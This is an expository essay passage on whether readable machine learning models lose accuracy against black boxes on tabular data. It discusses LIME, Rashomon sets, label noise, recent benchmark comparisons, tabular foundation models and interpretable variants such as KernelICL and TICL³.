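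Ribeiro and colleagues also give practical reasons for using a method like LIME. A team that uses a readable model is limited to that model's form of explanation, and if the team switches to a better model, users may have to learn a new kind of chart. With LIME, the team can replace the model and keep the chart. Readers also differ in how much detail they want. The paper cites one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050.

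They also concede that a readable model may be the better choice when the law or ethics requires an exact explanation, or when it can match a black box using a few carefully prepared variables.

Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of RiskSLIM and GOSDT, thinks the second of these conditions holds very often. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argued that there is often no accuracy gap between readable and black-box models on structured data with meaningful variables. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) also cites Rudin's point that differences between algorithms on such data are often small compared with the effects of tuning. Rudin also argued that high-stakes decisions shouldn't rest on post-hoc explanations, which are only approximations.

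LIME's weights can mislead whether or not a readable model would have predicted equally well, so the objection to approximate explanations doesn't depend on the claim about accuracy. But an explanation that matched a black box on every input would itself be a readable model with the same accuracy, and could replace it. This argument doesn't apply to LIME's explanations, because each covers only one prediction. A short weighted sum may be accurate for one patient and similar ones even if no readable formula fits all patients. We therefore can't settle by logic alone whether a readable replacement exists.

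### Why a simple model may be among the best

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give very different accounts of the same crimes. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) used the effect to argue for simple models.

They define the Rashomon set as all models *f* in a class for which

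error of *f* ≤ error of the best model + *θ*

When *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the set.

Suppose a complex class contains 100,000 models, of which 1% are good in this sense, and a simple class consists of 526 models drawn at random from the complex class. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%, so the simple class almost certainly contains a good model. If only 0.1% of the complex models are good, the simple class needs about 5,000 models to have the same chance of containing a good one.

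Nobody picks simple models at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. For real model classes, they replace the random draw with two conditions. First, every good complex model must have a simple counterpart with nearly the same outputs. Second, a small change in a model's outputs must not change its loss much. The simple counterpart then has nearly the same loss, so it is good too, as long as the original wasn't at the edge of the set of good models. The larger this set is, the more simple models it must contain.

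The first condition is much harder to meet when there are many variables. One of the standard results they list concerns functions that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, a bit like a decision tree's predictions. With *N* cells and *d* variables, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−1/*d*). Halving this error takes twice as many cells with one variable, but 1,024 times as many with ten. A function with that many cells is no longer simple. Real problems are often easier than this, because many variables hardly matter or their effects add up, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

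People also can't check directly whether the Rashomon set is large on unseen cases, which are the ones that matter. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a rule of thumb from Semenova and colleagues. If several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and it's worth searching for a simple model. The pneumonia data fit this pattern, since all five methods had an AUC between 0.843 and 0.858.

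Semenova and colleagues also found that as they allowed more complex models, the training error first fell, then levelled off while the share of good models started to shrink. This happened on all 52 data sets they tried. The point where the error levelled off was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

A large Rashomon set suggests that a good simple model exists, but finding it can be very hard when the model is a short decision tree or a score built from whole-number points.

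### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, asked why so many tables seem to have large Rashomon sets. Their answer is that the outcomes are noisy. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether that person finds a job, which no record can show in advance. They describe a path from noise to simple models:

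1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors.
2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models on held-out data, and switch to a simpler class.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good.

A numerical example illustrates the first two steps. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, the variance of its errors is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. If noise then reverses a random fifth of the outcomes, the model is wrong on 26% of cases and the variance is 0.19. The main term in the bound on the gap between training error and true error grows with the square root of the variance, so it becomes about 1.5 times as large.

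For the third step, they added noise to four real data sets and chose the depth of a greedy decision tree by cross-validation. More noise led to shallower trees. For the fourth step, they measured Rashomon ratios on 19 data sets. The ratio fell as trees grew deeper or linear models used more variables.

The fourth step shows only that models nearly as good as the best simple model are common within the simple class. It doesn't show that the best simple model is as good as the best complex one. The evidence for that comes from the third step, where the analyst has already seen the simpler class do better on held-out data.

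There is a more direct way to see why noise helps. If chance reverses a share *ρ* of the outcomes, a model's error rises from *L* to

*ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*) × *L*

and the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*ρ*. Suppose a black box is wrong on 10% of cases and a simple model on 11.5%. With a fifth of the outcomes reversed, they are wrong on 26.0% and 26.9%. The simple model used to be outside a one-point margin and is now inside it.

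Clean data leave much less room for alternatives. If the best model makes almost no mistakes, any other good model must agree with it almost everywhere. Semenova and colleagues prove that the average share of cases on which two good models disagree is at most

2*e*(1 − *e*) + 2*θ*

where *e* is the best model's error plus *θ*. With a margin of one point, this comes to 8% of cases if the best model is wrong on 2% of them, and 45% if it is wrong on 30%. These are upper limits, and Semenova and colleagues have no matching lower limit, so they also ran experiments. They reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets and counted all the good trees of a limited depth. On average the number of good trees rose with the noise.

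They conclude that black boxes aren't likely to be more accurate in fields such as criminal justice and health care. Whether that follows depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcome is partly random, a more complex model can add little accuracy. But if clerks have recorded some outcomes wrongly, the test data contain the same mistakes. In the example above, the measured gap would be 0.9 points, while the gap in predicting what actually happened would still be 1.5. Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world data sets are noisy, so this could matter quite often.

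### What the comparisons found

Simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones when the statistician David Hand compared them across a large public collection of data sets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites this comparison, which was then more than 15 years old. The remaining predictive power may still be worth having, so the paper recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, then moving on to an additive model, and measuring the improvement at each step.

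Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) made the most direct recent test in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. To keep the comparison fair, they tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability.

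A strict trade-off would mean that readability always reduces accuracy, and some readable models matching black boxes on some tables is enough to refute that. Readability may still reduce accuracy in some cases, but with 20 tables it's hard to say how often. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also points out that Kruschel and colleagues' criteria for interpretability gave decision trees a low rating, which is odd for a model that many people consider the easiest to read. Any claim about a trade-off depends on how the researchers measured accuracy and interpretability.

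The 2025 review that cites Rudin pooled published comparisons of additive models and neural networks on real tabular data. It found no significant average difference on any of three common measures. But the networks were plain ones, and the review notes a lack of comparisons with newer designs.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the 2026 comparison by Billa and colleagues, covers far more data. Billa's team started with a public collection of 450 data sets and removed the artificial ones, those with more than two classes and a few others. That left 137 problems that involved predicting a number and 79 yes-or-no problems. The team tested nine methods on the first group and seven on the second. It used four of the methods on both.

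| | Predicting a number | Yes-or-no problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | EBM, by a little |
| Next | Symbolic regression, additive neural network, polynomial regression | No clear order |
| Behind | Linear models, decision tree, nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |

The ranking on the left orders the methods by their average rank. When Billa's team compared the actual scores, the difference between the EBM and symbolic regression wasn't significant.

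The comparison has no black-box baseline, since every method in it counts as readable by the team's fairly generous definition. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, but they do show how much accuracy depends on which readable model a researcher picks. Someone who compared a neural network only with linear regression might blame readability for a loss of accuracy that an EBM would have avoided.

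The methods had no overall order on the yes-or-no problems, but there was still a noticeable gap between the best and worst method on many data sets. Different methods won on different data sets. Billa's team tried to predict the winner from features such as the number of cases, the balance between the two outcomes and the overlap between them, and mostly failed. They advise training several models and comparing them.

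Billa's team found that symbolic regression did worse relative to its rivals on larger data sets, and tripling its running time on ten of these made almost no difference. The team noticed that the chosen formulas stayed very short however much data there was, because the selection rule penalises length. Longer formulas could probably have captured finer patterns in the larger data sets, so the preference for short ones seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat, although the team didn't test a rule that penalised length less.

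Optimal decision trees were much smaller than greedy ones and only slightly less accurate, but they took roughly 100 times as long to train.

Billa's team also tested the models on outcomes unlike those in training, for example by leaving out the highest quarter of the values and then having the models predict them. The EBM, symbolic regression and the additive neural network stayed at the top of the ranking, while polynomial regression and decision trees dropped. Most comparisons skip this kind of test, though it can matter more than a point or two of ordinary accuracy. For example, test data from the same hospitals did not reveal that the pneumonia model's asthma term was misleading.

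Comparing prediction errors isn't enough to judge a model with physical parameters, because a hybrid model can predict well even when its parameter values are badly wrong.

### A higher standard to match

For years, boosted trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost were the leading black-box models for tabular data. They now have strong competition from tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained once on a huge number of tables. A user gives the model a new table containing rows with known outcomes and rows whose outcomes are to be predicted, and it predicts those outcomes without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

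*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes how fast the tables these models can handle have grown. The first model, TabPFN, came out in 2022. It was trained on millions of artificial data sets and could handle about 1,000 rows. The second version, according to *OmniTabBench* (2026), suits tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. TabPFN-2.5 handles 50,000 rows and does as well as complex combinations of models tuned automatically for four hours. A rival, TabICL, can handle 500,000 rows.

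*TabArena* (2025) used about 25 million training runs to test 16 models on 51 tables, chosen from 1,053 as representative of real use. It found that recent neural networks performed as well as boosted trees or better, as did foundation models on small data. Combining several models often improved the results greatly. A combination is even harder to read than its parts, so this widens the gap between the most accurate option and a readable one.

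The analyst firm AIMultiple has compared some of the newest models. On tables with 1,001 to 10,000 rows that mixed numbers and categories, the foundation model LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 0.855, while the best older method, CatBoost, had 0.834. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst of the five methods in the pneumonia study. On small tables of only numbers, logistic regression was still fairly close to LimiX-2, at 0.912 against 0.937, but on small mixed tables it fell to 0.775.

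These results weaken the older evidence that making a model readable doesn't reduce its accuracy. Kruschel and colleagues published their comparison in September 2024, before most of these models existed. An additive model that matched the best black boxes of that time may now be a point or two behind. Logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models on mixed tables, so we can't infer from its low score there how far behind an EBM would be.

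### Readable versions of the new models

Researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of foundation models while making their predictions easier to inspect. The methods differ a good deal in how much of the computation a person can read.

GAMformer, a 2024 method that Miftachov and colleagues describe, uses a foundation model to produce a curve for each variable from the training table in a single pass. Predictions then come from the curves alone, as in any additive model. Because the foundation model replaces only the training procedure, the finished model is fully readable, but it also has the usual limits of an additive model.

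Miftachov and colleagues' own method, KernelICL, keeps the network and replaces only its last step. Each prediction becomes a weighted average of known outcomes:

prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + …

Here *y* is 1 for a training case that had the outcome and 0 for one that didn't. The weights add up to 1. In one version, each weight is proportional to *e*^(−*γ* × distance²), where the distance is between the network's representations of the new case and the training case. If the three most similar patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two had the disease, the predicted risk is 80%. A doctor could look up those three patients and decide whether the comparison makes sense.

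On 55 data sets, KernelICL performed about as well as existing foundation models. But the number of cases behind a prediction varies. Miftachov and colleagues measure it with the perplexity of the weights, which is 10 if ten cases count equally and about 2.8 for the three patients above. A large *γ* concentrates the weight on a few cases, and a small one can spread it over thousands, too many for anyone to check. Miftachov and colleagues describe the choice of *γ* as a trade-off between accuracy and inspectability. The doctor also can't see why the network treats these patients as similar.

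Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, build a weighted sum for each new case instead. Their method, TICL³, works in four steps:

1. It runs a foundation model, TabICLv2, on all the training cases, always hiding the case's own outcome, and fits one weighted sum to the predicted probabilities.
2. For a new case, it finds the training cases that the foundation model represents most similarly.
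3. It fits a second weighted sum to the errors that the first one makes on those cases.
4. It adds the two sums together and uses the result to make the prediction.

Suppose the shared weight for age is 0.004 per year and the local correction is 0.002. For a patient 20 years older than average, age adds 20 × 0.006, or 0.12, to the score for the disease. This looks much like a LIME explanation, which approximates a model's prediction. Here the model uses the sum to make the prediction itself, so the weights always match the final calculation.

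Over 386 evaluations on classification benchmarks, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 (69%). A few years ago, these results would have put a method with exact weights ahead of nearly any black box.

Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't show how the variables influence which similar cases are chosen or how the weights themselves are fitted. If the patient were ten years older, the foundation model might pick different cases, which would produce a different sum. We therefore can't use the weight of 0.006 to work out how the prediction would change with age, although it looks as if we could.

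Like a concept bottleneck model, KernelICL and TICL³ each put a short final calculation on top of a large network, so a person can follow the last step but not the whole computation. Their results are good evidence that making the last step readable reduces accuracy very little on tabular data, but much weaker evidence about models that are readable from start to finish.

### Images and language

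Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 argument has held up well for images and text. Unlike a column in a medical table, a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel but not the scene, so a rule about particular pixels is useless. In text, the difficulty is the number of word combinations. An additive model can include a few pairs of variables, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and the meaning of many sentences depends on more than two words at once.

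The Rashomon argument doesn't help much here either. Many good networks for recognising objects in photographs may well exist, but no known class of small, readable models comes close to imitating them, so Semenova and colleagues' first condition isn't met. The labels are also often fairly clean, since people mostly agree on whether a photograph shows a dog.

Redesigned networks haven't closed this gap. XNNTab is built for tabular data, weight-sparse transformers need far more computing power than ordinary models, and concept bottleneck models still rely on a large, unreadable network.

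The boundary between tables and raw data is blurred, because someone often had to produce the table from images, recordings or notes. For example, anyone can add up the six findings in the 2HELPS2B seizure score, but five of them are patterns that a trained person has to recognise in an EEG. The score is readable because a specialist interprets the EEG first. A hospital that wanted to automate that step would need a neural network, which would probably be a black box.
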